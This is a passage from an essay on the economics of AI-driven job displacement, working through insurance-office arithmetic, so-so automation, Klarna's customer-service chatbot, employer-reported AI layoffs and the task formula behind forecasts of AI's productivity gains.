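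Both explanations of how machines got past Polanyi's problem seem to apply to language models. Training on text extracts patterns from what people have written, as Autor described, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, including methods no person would use. Polanyi's problem stopped programs that needed instructions, but a program that imitates finished work needs only examples of it, and lawyers, accountants and programmers produce a great many. From an employer's point of view, then, "mimic" seems an odd criticism.

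Kelsey Piper made the argument about language models in Vox's *AI doesn’t have to reason to take your job* (2025), two weeks after Apple published its puzzle experiments. Piper grants that calling the models shallow mimics was understandable in 2023, when they kept failing basic tasks. By 2025 Piper was still hearing the claim, particularly from academics in linguistics and philosophy, and thought that repeating it did readers a disservice. Videos about the Apple paper drew millions of views, and many summaries dwelt on the claim that AI can't reason. Piper is right that people can't tell from a verdict on "true" reasoning whether their jobs are safe. But an employer would want to know the puzzle scores, whatever philosophers call the failure, because a system that collapses when a problem gets longer may collapse at work too.

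### What a toaster replaced

Katja Grace's *Automated intelligence is not AI* (2020) gives examples that don't involve computers. Someone making toast over a fire has to watch the bread, recognize when it is done and keep adjusting the distance. A toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable heat source for the right time. Cleaning an oven by hand takes planning and an ability to recognize different kinds of dirt, while a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. A sculptor carving a chocolate rabbit has to know what rabbits look like, but someone using a mold doesn't, because that knowledge is already in the mold's shape.

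A toaster can make toast without understanding it. Designing it took intelligence, but the machine needs none, because the slot and the timer remove everything in the task that called for attention. A footnote in the 2003 paper cites the economist Herbert Simon's remark that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Autor later described Google's driverless car in similar terms, as closer to a train on invisible tracks than to a human driver, because it depended on maps that people had prepared in great detail.

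Grace also explains why people keep doing some jobs by hand. Human intelligence is flexible, so someone is usually available to handle whatever comes up, whereas a special tool has to be built first. The tool is worth building only if the same problem comes up often enough. If it costs *F* to develop and saves *s* each time, it pays for itself after *F*/*s* uses. A $50,000 device that saves a dollar per slice of toast pays for itself after 50,000 slices. For a problem that comes up twice a year, it makes more sense to have a person handle it.

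A single language model can draft letters, check contracts and write code. Setting it up for another task may take an afternoon, so tasks that were too rare to justify a separate machine become worth automating. But the toaster was reliable because people controlled what bread went into it, and an office that takes whatever arrives in the mail has given up that control.

### Automation and autonomy

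In *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes the two abilities that the toaster and the cook represent. Cognitive automation means putting human skills and concepts into software, either by writing rules or by fitting a model to a dense sample of examples, and then using the software for tasks people normally do. Cognitive autonomy would be an artificial mind's ability to set its own goals and adapt to situations its makers never foresaw. Chollet compares existing AI to a cartoon character, which can be very lifelike, but only in the scenes somebody has drawn.

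Automation and intelligence differ in how they handle the unexpected. Automation can at best cope with "known unknowns" in known tasks. For example, developers don't know which customer will call next, but they know roughly what customers call about. Intelligence, as Chollet defines it, copes with "unknown unknowns". Automation is therefore expensive, because its makers have to anticipate every kind of situation or collect examples of it. They also have to hope that next year's mix of situations will be the same.

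Chollet was writing when driverless taxis had only begun to carry passengers, and AI's work in mathematics in 2026 contradicts the flat statement that AI has no ability to adapt to situations it wasn't designed for. The distinction between doing known tasks and adapting to new ones is still useful for thinking about jobs. Chollet expects automation to reach every industry and every product, yet concludes that AI is about "making computers do more, not replacing humans." That doesn't follow, because a machine that can do only known tasks can still replace someone whose job consists entirely of such tasks.

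Familiarity isn't enough, because somebody also has to be able to tell whether the work is good. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), a paper on dividing decisions between people and AI in companies, considers how routine a situation is, how serious the consequences are, how clear the goals are and how limited the range of possible solutions is. According to the paper, AI can search a wider range of solutions than people can but struggles to act without a defined, measurable goal. A manager may have handled a hundred quarrels between colleagues and still be unable to say what counts as a good outcome. Without a standard for good outcomes, there is little to train a machine on or check its work against.

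### Twenty workers and two thousand claims

Suppose an insurance office has 20 employees who each settle 100 claims a week. Of these 2,000 claims, 95 percent are familiar and 5 percent are new in some way that matters. The office buys a machine that gets every familiar claim right and every new one wrong, as the recombination claim would predict.

Suppose first that the machine can recognize the 100 new claims and set them aside, and that a new claim takes no longer to settle than any other. One employee can then settle all the new claims that were once divided among twenty. The other 19 lose their jobs, even though the machine settles only familiar kinds of claims.

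New claims probably take longer than familiar ones. If each takes five times as long, new claims already took up about 21 percent of the staff's time, and the office needs a little over four people.

Now suppose that nobody can pick out the new claims in advance. A claim for water damage looks like hundreds of others until page nine, which shows that the tenant owned the pipe. The machine produces 2,000 confident answers, 100 of them wrong, and a person has to check every claim to find the errors. If checking a claim takes as long as settling it, all 20 employees stay, even though the machine is as capable as before.

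A quicker check gives a result in between. If people check every claim in a tenth of the usual time and then settle the new ones themselves, the checking takes two employees and the new claims take one.

| What the office has to do | Employees needed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Settle only the new claims, which the machine sets aside | 1 |
| The same, but new claims take five times as long | About 4 |
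| Look over every claim in a tenth of the usual time, then settle the new ones | 3 |
| Look over every claim in half the usual time, then settle the new ones | 11 |
| Work through every claim in full | 20 |

So even if every case still needs a person, either nobody or 17 people out of 20 could lose their jobs. The patient camp's argument that someone must check everything, even when a system is right 99 percent of the time, is incomplete without an estimate of how long the checking takes.

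Real systems will sort cases imperfectly. Suppose the machine flags 90 of the 100 new claims and mistakenly flags 190 of the familiar ones. Three employees can handle the 280 flagged claims, but ten new ones remain each week among the 1,720 that nobody checks. To catch them, the office would have to check 172 claims for every error it finds, which is worth doing only if preventing one error justifies the work of 172 checks. It probably doesn't for lost luggage, but it almost certainly does for a hospital using the same arrangement to set drug doses. A machine that sorts its own work also has to assess that work reasonably accurately, which the models that Epoch AI tested did not do.

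The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) warns against automating wherever possible and improving from there, and compares imperfect automation to jumping halfway across a canyon. The comparison fits the office that can't sort its claims, which saves nothing until the machine is nearly perfect or the checking gets much faster. But if the office can sort them, a machine that handled only half the claims would already replace close to half the staff.

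Offices also have beginners and experts, and the beginners pass difficult cases upward. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models a firm in which AI answers some of the questions that used to go to an expert. The number of workers one expert can support is

*s* = 1 / [(1 − *r*)*t*ᶜ + (*r* − *x*)(*t*ᵛ + *h t*ᶜ)]

Here *x* is the share of problems the workers can solve alone, and *r* is the share that the workers and the AI can cover together. The expert spends time *t*ᶜ on each problem beyond *r*, spends time *t*ᵛ checking each of the AI's answers, and redoes the fraction *h* that are wrong.

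Invented numbers can illustrate the formula. Each worker meets one problem an hour and can solve 80 percent of them, and the expert needs an hour for each of the rest. Without AI, one expert supports five workers. The firm then adds an AI that raises coverage to 95 percent. The expert takes 15 minutes to check each AI answer, and one in ten is wrong. The expert can now support nearly ten workers. But in the model, the firm responds by hiring cheaper workers who know less. If they can solve only half the problems alone, the expert has to check many more AI answers and can support fewer than the original five workers. The firm may be better off anyway because it pays lower wages, but it still needs its experts.

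### How much new work mass automation can tolerate

Someone who thinks language models only recombine what they have seen, and who nevertheless expects mass automation, has to assume two things about work. Let *n* be the share of today's working time that goes to new cases, and let *v* be the time people would spend looking over the machine's work, as a share of the same total. People keep *n* + *v* of the work and machines take the rest. If a "large share" of paid work means at least half, then

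*n* + *v* ≤ 1/2

This is less demanding than the 95 percent in the insurance office might suggest. A believer can accept that a third of all working time goes to new problems, as long as checking takes no more than a sixth. But someone who thinks that only 5 percent of work is new can't expect mass automation if checking takes half as long as doing the work did. Krugman's claim that much of what skilled workers do is souped-up autocorrect amounts to saying that *n* is small, but he would also need to address *v*.

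The number of jobs lost also depends on whether the new part of the work is confined to a few tasks or spread across all of them. Christensen's objection was that the last 5 to 10 percent of a task needs abstract thought, not that one task in twenty does. If every claim involves three minutes of real thinking in an hour of paperwork, a person has to work on every claim and read the file first. If the reading takes 15 minutes, the office needs six of its 20 employees, instead of the one it would need if only one claim in twenty required thought. That is still a loss of 14 jobs, so Christensen's premise protects workers only if reading the file takes most of the hour.

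"New" has to mean new to the machine. A tax rule that a small-town accountant meets once in a career may appear thousands of times in the training data, while the habits of the accountant's oldest client, though familiar in the office, don't appear at all. The share of work that is new also changes. Once someone has settled an unfamiliar claim, it can serve as an example for the next version of the machine, and when the law changes, many familiar claims become unfamiliar again.

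The 2003 data can't show how many hours of a bookkeeper's week go to problems without precedent, because Autor and colleagues only ranked jobs against one another by how much routine work they involved. An office could run the machine alongside its staff for a few months, count the cases the machine got wrong, and time how long people took to notice.

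## How a machine that does the job worse can still replace the worker

The insurance office with 20 employees kept enough people to catch the machine's mistakes, but an employer can also choose to tolerate mistakes. If the office sends all 2,000 answers to customers unchecked, 100 of them will be wrong each week, but it can lay off all 20 employees. Someone who thinks language models are unreliable mimics can therefore still expect them to take many jobs, provided employers accept the worse work.

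### Why an employer might accept bad work

Cory Doctorow first applied his warning about the salesman who convinces your boss to US federal workers. On his site, Pluralistic, he also applies it to a hospital that buys software for reading X-rays. The hospital could use the software as a second opinion and have its radiologists look again whenever it disagrees with them, which would cost more but prevent mistakes. Doctorow thinks investors are instead counting on the hospital to fire all but one of its radiologists and have the last one review the software's judgments as fast as it produces them. Nobody can stay alert through long shifts of checking output that is nearly always right. In Doctorow's view, the remaining radiologist is there to take the blame when the software is wrong.

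In a talk that Willison (2025) quotes, Doctorow said AI companies promise investors that the boss will keep half of the fired worker's salary and give the AI company the other half. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, Doctorow (2026) called worrying about whether AI can do your job a blind alley. That seems too strong, because how badly the machine does the job affects how long the boss will keep using the machine.

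The Dutch programmer Bert Hubert makes a similar forecast that doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. In *AI: Guaranteed to disrupt our economies*, Hubert responds to the common complaints that ChatGPT isn't really intelligent and that someone has to check its answers. Hubert says companies "don't give a hoot about this" and will do anything legal that saves money. Hubert compares the machine with the service a company offers now, which may be a helpdesk run as cheaply as possible or a recruiter skimming thousands of CVs. People do those jobs badly too, so the machine may be no worse. Hubert says the city of Rotterdam has already left important decisions to mediocre AI.

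Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), share Doctorow's low opinion of the machines but expect a different outcome. Hanna told GeekWire that AI won't take people's jobs but "will likely make your job shittier." Hanna sees few cases in which the tools replace a whole job. Employers imagine that they do, lay people off, and then rehire them as gig workers or find someone else in the supply chain to do the work. Those who stay may have to supervise a chatbot. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Taking on the AI Con*, Hanna recalled that the coding tool Copilot had given a programmer at Microsoft a fix that treated the symptom of a bug but not its cause, and that the programmer then had to work to get Copilot to write tests.

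Part of this disagreement is about what counts as taking a job. If a company lays someone off and rehires them by the hour, they have lost a job in the ordinary sense, but this isn't displacement because no machine has taken over the task. Hanna's view does make a distinct prediction, though. If machines can't do the work, people still have to, so the number of people working should stay roughly steady while their pay and conditions get worse.

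### So-so automation

*Automation and New Tasks*, by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), explains how a mediocre machine can harm workers more than a brilliant one. The paper treats production as a range of tasks, each done by either labor or capital (machines and software). Automation moves a task from labor to capital, which affects the demand for labor in two ways. The displacement effect lowers demand because workers lose the task. The productivity effect raises demand because production gets cheaper, output grows, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.

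Suppose a firm pays a worker 100 to do a task. If the firm looks only at cost, it will replace the worker with a machine whether the machine costs 95 or 20. But the first machine saves 5 and the second saves 80, and the productivity effect is proportional to the saving. The machine that costs 95 is so-so automation, which is just cheap enough to replace workers but not good enough to raise productivity much.

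To see how the two effects add up, take the total that employers pay for labor, which equals output times labor's share of output. In the simplest version of the model, labor's share is the same as the share of tasks that people do. Suppose machines take over some tasks and that share falls from 60 to 57 percent. Total pay then drops by 5 percent unless output grows. If the economy has the same workers and capital as before, output grows by roughly

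3% × ln(100/*c*)

where *c* is what the machine costs for a task that costs 100 by hand.

| Cost of the machine | Growth in output | Change in total pay |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.15% | Down 5% |
| 20 | 5% | About even |
| 10 | 7% | Up 2% |

In this example, workers as a group gain only if the machine does the task for less than a fifth of what the worker costs. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out new investment and new kinds of task, both of which would help workers over time.

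Acemoglu and Restrepo give automated customer service as an example of a so-so technology, since it replaced people but has a reputation for low quality. Acemoglu also mentions self-checkouts and airlines' phone menus, according to Robohub. So-so technologies are most likely where wages are low, because replacing a worker there saves little.

Scherer argued that systems which fail to raise productivity won't eliminate many jobs. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, such systems still could. Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity, which Hanna cites against the hype, also doesn't imply that jobs are safe. But someone who expects so-so automation can't also expect the productivity boom that Krugman found plausible in 2023.

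There is some historical evidence for so-so automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labor in the United States by 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks for people raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement lowered it by 0.7 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. Productivity growth slowed in the second period, although more automation should have raised it. So-so technologies would explain the slowdown. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo infer automation indirectly, from falls in labor's share of an industry's income that wages and the cost of capital can't explain. Anything else that reduced labor's share, such as employers gaining more power over wages, would therefore look like automation in their figures. Restrepo later surveyed the research and found wide but only qualitative support for displacement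 effects.

### Who pays for the mistakes

A machine's errors add to its cost. Let *w* be the wage, *m* the cost of the machine, *p* its error rate and *ℓ* the firm's own loss from each error. The firm automates if

*m* + *pℓ* < *w*

Suppose a worker costs 100 per task, while a machine costs 20 but gets 10 percent of tasks wrong. Each error does 1,000 worth of damage, or 100 per task on average. If the firm bears all the damage, the machine costs it 20 + 100 = 120 per task, so it keeps the worker. If customers bear half, the machine costs the firm 20 + 50 = 70, so it automates. The firm is then 30 better off per task, but its customers are 50 worse off, and society pays 120 for work that used to cost 100. The machine is cheaper for the firm whenever other people bear more than a fifth of the damage.

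Hubert would object that the worker in this example never makes a mistake. Suppose the worker gets 3 percent of tasks wrong. If the firm bears all the damage, the worker now costs 130 and the machine costs 120. The firm automates, and society is better off, even though the machine makes more than three times as many errors.

Doctorow's salesman changes the boss's estimate of *p*. A boss who believes the machine errs 2 percent of the time will think it costs 40, buy it, and lose money. The last radiologist in the hospital, by taking the blame, lowers *ℓ*, the hospital's own loss, without making the software more accurate.

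The even split of the fired worker's salary is hard to achieve. If the AI company charged 50 instead of 20, a firm whose customers bear half the damage would pay 100 in total, the same as the wage, so it would gain nothing by firing the worker. To charge that much, the AI company needs a more accurate machine or a client that can pass on more of the damage.

### Klarna

The most famous case is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments. In early 2024, it introduced a customer service chatbot built with OpenAI's technology. Within a month, according to OpenAI, the chatbot was handling two-thirds of Klarna's service chats, doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and satisfying customers as well as human agents did.

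In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the company was recruiting people again. But it had so far recruited only two freelancers, in a pilot scheme, and still wasn't replacing employees who left. A week later, Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that headlines about a retreat were wrong and that the chatbot was doing the work of about 800 people. By the third quarter, according to Customer Experience Dive, the chatbot was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million.

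Klarna kept the automation and added a few people for the difficult conversations. Customer Experience Dive reports that Siemiatkowski has since described AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as a "VIP experience".

The chatbot answered easy questions, such as whether a payment had gone through, and left the hard ones to people, so its equal satisfaction scores don't show that it was as good as the agents. The tech writer Gergely Orosz tested it in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed the conversation to a person, but didn't make things up. That sounds more like the insurance office whose machine could set the new claims aside than like a bad replacement.

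Klarna is also a doubtful example of so-so automation. In the papers for its stock market listing, Klarna put the chatbot's savings at $39 million in 2024. For the work of about 800 people, that is nearly $49,000 each, which is a lot to save on a customer service job, though The Information called the savings "pitifully small". Klarna was about to sell shares, so its figure may be generous.

It's even less clear who lost work. Siemiatkowski says that nobody lost a job to the chatbot, because the agents worked for outside firms, which moved them to other clients. Klarna is in a poor position to know what happened to all of them. It also credits AI with helping it double its revenue since late 2022 while its own headcount fell by 49 percent. But Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future* attributes the cuts to Klarna's losses, which Siemiatkowski blamed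 partly on his own overhiring. Silicon Canals notes that Klarna had also laid off about 700 people in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Like Klarna's, other companies' job cuts have several causes. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce. Its total for November was 75,321 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers blamed 28 percent of these on AI and a third on market and economic conditions (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21 percent of the total (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

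Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) warns that these are the employers' own explanations and that nobody has checked them. Employers blamed AI for 112,713 cuts from January to July, fewer than 9,000 from August to October, and nearly 21,000 in November alone. It's unlikely that AI almost stopped replacing workers for three months and then started again. The figures probably reflect when a few large companies announced cuts and how they chose to explain them.

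The management scholar Peter Cappelli, quoted in CFO Brew's *'AI-related' layoffs may not be all they appear*, says some of the layoffs companies attribute to AI are spin, because "it's the kind of thing investors want to hear." Other companies cut staff in one product area to pay for AI in another. AI does cause these layoffs, but no machine does the work of the people who left, so the cuts are not evidence that a bad machine can replace a worker.

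The count also misses some displacement. A company that stops replacing people who leave, or drops a contract with an outside call center, has no layoffs to announce, and much of what Klarna did with its chatbot took these two forms. The number of cuts that employers blame on AI could therefore be higher or lower than the number of jobs lost to machines. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labor data don't show AI replacing workers en masse.

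### How long bad replacements last

A firm that overestimates a machine loses money and has a reason to undo its mistake. McDonald's gave up on AI order-taking at its drive-throughs after a three-year trial in which the system tried to add bacon to ice cream and gave one customer 260 Chicken McNuggets. Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant led to delays and breakdowns, and Elon Musk later admitted it was a mistake, according to MIT Sloan. In both cases the errors were obvious, and the company bore much of the cost.

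Other companies will make the same mistake. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova cites, only one AI project in four had delivered the promised return, yet 64 percent of the executives said fear of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand their value. Rehiring is fairly common too. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) mentions studies in which about a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI have rehired some of them or regretted the decision. The other two-thirds have done neither, and some of the companies that regretted the decision may not have reversed it.

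A firm that passes the damage on to its customers has less reason to change course. It will lose business only if customers can recognize bad service and go elsewhere. Few people choose an airline by its phone menu, and once every airline has one, switching doesn't help. The problem is worse in Doctorow's government examples, because people can't apply for food stamps or parole anywhere else.

Courts can make the firm pay for the machine's errors. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot did, but it had to give the customer $880 anyway. Most people won't go to court over a sum like that, though. In the example where customers bear half the damage, each error costs the customer 500. If one in ten of these customers makes the firm pay, the firm's cost rises only from 70 to 75, and it keeps the machine. Six in ten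 would have to do so before the worker was as cheap.

When companies do rehire, the new jobs may be worse than the old ones, as Hanna expects. Klarna's recruits are freelancers in what Siemiatkowski calls an "Uber type of setup". Hanna's prediction and Doctorow's can both come true at one company if it dismisses people because of a sales pitch and then rehires some of them on worse terms.

A bad replacement may also last because it gets better. In the example, if the firm bears all the damage from errors, a machine with a 10 percent error rate costs more than the worker, but one with a rate below 8 percent costs less. Klarna's chatbot couldn't at first tell customers why the company had refused them a service, but by May 2025 it could. If models keep improving, a machine that a company adopted too early may become good enough before anyone replaces it.

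Mass automation would require machines to take over half of all paid work, and bad replacements seem unlikely to spread that far. They last where the people harmed by their errors, such as benefit claimants, job applicants and helpdesk callers, can't easily leave or complain. Much other office work goes to managers in the same company or to business clients, who are more likely to notice errors and can refuse to pay for them. For that work, an employer will keep the machine only if its lower price makes up for the errors.

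## Turning a view of what AI can do into a number for output and jobs

Many forecasts of AI's economic effect add up the money that employers across the economy would save by replacing workers with cheaper machines. The calculation has four inputs, and an opinion about whether language models are intelligent affects only some of them.

### The task formula

The usual calculation comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2024. It relies on Hulten's theorem, about what happens when one part of an economy gets cheaper. Suppose that part accounts for 10 percent of all costs and its cost falls by 20 percent. The economy can then produce what it did before with 2 percent fewer resources, so total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labor and capital combined, rises by about 2 percent. For AI, the formula is

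gain in TFP ≈ *E* × *A* × *S* × *L*

*E* is the share of tasks exposed to AI, meaning tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. *A* is the share of those tasks that firms will find worth automating within the period. *S* is the share of the labor cost that AI saves on each automated task. *L* is labor's share of the total cost, which for most tasks also includes equipment or buildings.

Acemoglu's estimate for ten years is

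0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percent, which is about 0.07 percent a year. Out of every 1,000 workers' time, exposed tasks take up 200 workers' worth. Firms automate 46 workers' worth of them and save 12 workers' worth of labor.

The 27 percent comes from early experiments with call center staff and people doing writing tasks. As Cunningham (2025) notes in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Acemoglu thinks these tasks were unusually easy for AI to learn, so he lowers his estimate of the gain by about a quarter, to 0.53 percent, to allow for harder ones. A task is easy in this sense if it has an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Gary Marcus had the same worry about work that no computer can check.

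### How raters decide what AI can do

Acemoglu's 20 percent is based on ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper used O*NET, a US government database that breaks down about 1,000 occupations into more than 19,000 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed without making the result worse. The task counted as directly exposed (E1) if ChatGPT alone could do that, and went into a second class (E2) if it would take extra software that could be built around the model. The raters were GPT-4 and a group of people, mostly contractors with experience of reviewing AI output for OpenAI.

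Eloundou and colleagues report three totals:

| Measure | What it counts | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| α | E1 only | About 15% |
| β | E1 plus half of E2 | Over 30% |
| ζ | E1 plus all of E2 | About 50% |

None of these is a forecast. Eloundou and colleagues don't predict when anyone will build or use the extra software, and they count a task as exposed whether AI would help the worker or replace them.

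The half credit that β gives E2 tasks is a convention, but changing it greatly changes how many workers count as exposed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used the 2023 ratings to count the US workers in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5. The count is 5.5 million with no credit for E2 tasks, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues say no data can settle how much credit is right. That is true of software nobody has built yet, but raters can look at what existing software does.

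They also had seven newer AI models rate the tasks again, with recent news and research to consult. Most of these models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had, and far fewer as dependent on future software. The scores for some occupations changed a lot. In the version Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match how people use Claude, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89.

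People and GPT-4 agreed 81 percent of the time about whether a task was directly exposed, but that agreement is weaker than it looks. Two raters who each picked 15 percent of the tasks at random would agree about 75 percent of the time, mostly on tasks neither had picked. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) presents a different exposure measure, which has a correlation of about 0.9 with β across occupations. The correlation drops to about 0.4 once physical tasks are set aside. Roofers score lower than lawyers on both measures, but the two often differ on which office jobs are most exposed.

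The ratings also depend on the age of the AI that does the rating. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found that older models rated the same tasks as less exposed than newer models did. More fundamentally, Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is largely invalid if occupations don't divide neatly into tasks.

### How 0.7 percent became 20 percent

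*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) uses Acemoglu's formula to estimate a gain of about 20 percent over ten years. The new input to the formula comes from an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either with one of 13 language models or without AI. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work, plus a bonus if it was good. Excluding bonuses, those with AI earned 81.3 percent more per minute. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time a task took by about 8 percent.

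Merali assumes that this trend will continue and uses its value five years ahead to represent the decade:

1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 ≈ 1.751

This is a productivity gain of 175 percent. The estimate for the whole economy is then

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

This calculation differs from Acemoglu's in two ways. It leaves out the 23 percent, and it uses 1.751 for the share of labor cost that AI saves, although that share can't exceed 1.

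Merali's definitions show what happened. Base pay was the same for every acceptable task, so earnings per minute are, as the paper puts it, "functionally the inverse of time taken". The 175 percent is therefore a gain in output per hour. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 1/2.75, or 36 percent, of the time for each task, so the saving is 64 percent. In general, a productivity gain of *g* is a saving of *g*/(1 + *g*). With that correction, the result is

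0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57 ≈ 7 percent

and with the 23 percent restored it is 1.7 percent. The labor in the exposed tasks makes up only 0.199 × 0.57, or about 11 percent, of all costs. Even if AI did that work for nothing, the formula couldn't give 20 percent.

Confusing time saved with the gain in output per hour is an easy mistake to miss because it barely matters when gains are small. A 27 percent gain in output per hour is a 21 percent saving in time. But if AI cuts the time for a task by 80 percent, output per hour rises by 400 percent, and a forecaster who enters the wrong figure will be off by a factor of five.

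The 20 percent can be defended in one way. Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, because it assumes that the cheaper tasks keep their present weight in the economy. If people switch to whatever has become cheap, the gain is larger. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher the more readily people switch. If *w* is the share of costs affected and *p* is the new cost as a fraction of the old, a standard formula gives

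gain = [(1 − *w*) + *w* *p*¹⁻ᶳ]^(1/(σ − 1)) − 1

where the small s stands for σ. With *w* at 0.113 and *p* at 0.36, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | What happens to spending on the cheaper tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It falls as far as their cost does | 8% |
| 1 | It stays the same share of all spending | 12% |
| 2 | Its share more than doubles | 20% |

So Merali's figure would be right if σ were 2. But Merali doesn't argue for that, and what happened when programmers began using AI suggests that σ is well below 1.

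Merali has a better case for dropping the 23 percent. That figure comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, in which the cost of building a system often made automation unprofitable. An existing language model costs very little to run compared with a consultant's wage. But dropping the factor means assuming that firms will automate every exposed task in the country. The right value is probably between 23 and 100 percent, which puts the result between 1.7 and 7 percent.

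None of this rules out a 20 percent gain. Merali projects ten years of progress in how much time AI saves but keeps exposure at 19.9 percent, although better models should also help with more tasks. If half of all tasks were exposed and firms automated all of them, a 64 percent saving would give a gain of 18 percent. Anyone making that forecast would have to defend those different assumptions.

### Which inputs depend on how intelligent the machine is

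Exposure depends directly on what AI can do. Someone who believes language models fail at anything new should count fewer tasks as exposed. Someone who thinks they are unreliable should assume a smaller saving, because people have to check the work and redo some of it. Expectations about progress affect both exposure and the saving over time.

Anthropic's estimates of productivity gains show how much reliability matters. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that AI cut this by about 80 percent. From this, Anthropic calculated that widespread use could raise annual labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company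 roughly halved this figure after counting the tasks at which Claude failed. Among requests from other companies' software, Claude succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 percent of tasks that would take more than five hours. The claim that language models are unreliable was correct about these tasks, but about half of the estimated gain remained.

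The share of tasks worth automating depends only partly on what the machine can do, and labor's share of costs does not depend on the machine's intelligence at all. Wages, the cost of reorganizing a company, and the law also affect which tasks are worth automating. A hospital with software that reads scans perfectly still has to deal with regulators, insurers and the question of who is liable for a mistake. Cunningham cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that regulation could reduce Europe's gains from AI by more than 30 percent if it halves exposure to AI wherever it applies.

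The next table combines two views of what AI can do with three assumptions about the share of exposed tasks that firms automate. The pessimistic view is based on Eloundou and colleagues' lowest exposure figure and Acemoglu's saving. The optimistic view is based on Eloundou and colleagues' highest exposure figure and the corrected saving from Merali's projection.

| View of AI | Firms automate 5% | 23% | All |
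|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist: 15% exposed, 27% saved | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Optimist: 50% exposed, 64% saved | 0.9% | 4.2% | 18% |

An optimist about AI who expects companies to adopt it very slowly will forecast a smaller gain than a pessimist who expects every company to use it. Switching from the pessimist's view of what AI can do to the optimist's multiplies the forecast gain by about eight, while raising adoption from 5 percent of exposed tasks to all of them multiplies it by 20.

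Published forecasts vary even more. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports estimates of AI's addition to annual growth that range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. The highest come from growth models with full or nearly full automation, not from the task formula. But estimates from the task formula can also differ widely. Aghion and Bunel used it with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

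The formula can also test whether someone's beliefs are consistent. In 2023, Krugman found it plausible that "souped-up autocorrect" would raise labor productivity by 15 percent over a decade. Labor productivity usually rises more than TFP, by a factor of about 1.5 in Aghion and Bunel's work, because firms also invest in more equipment. Krugman's figure therefore implies a TFP gain of about 10 percent, which requires AI to save about 18 percent of all labor costs (0.10/0.57). That would happen if half of all tasks were exposed to AI, firms automated 70 percent of them, and AI saved half the cost of each. A machine that only recombines familiar material could save that much, but only if recombination is enough to do a much larger share of the economy's work than Acemoglu believes.

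Mass automation implies a larger gain. If machines do half of all paid work and cost almost nothing, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.57, or 29 percent. If they cost 5 percent less than the people they replace, the gain is 1.4 percent. So anyone who expects mass automation within ten years but hardly any growth in output must think the machines will cost nearly as much as the people they replace, as in so-so automation.

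The formula omits some effects, including new products and faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls research one of the most important ways AI could affect the economy and argues that even a mild change in how research is done could double the rate of productivity growth. That is a fair objection to any claim that 0.7 percent is AI's total effect, but it applies less to the formula itself, which measures only what firms save on work they already do.

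### Why output rises less than the speed of a task

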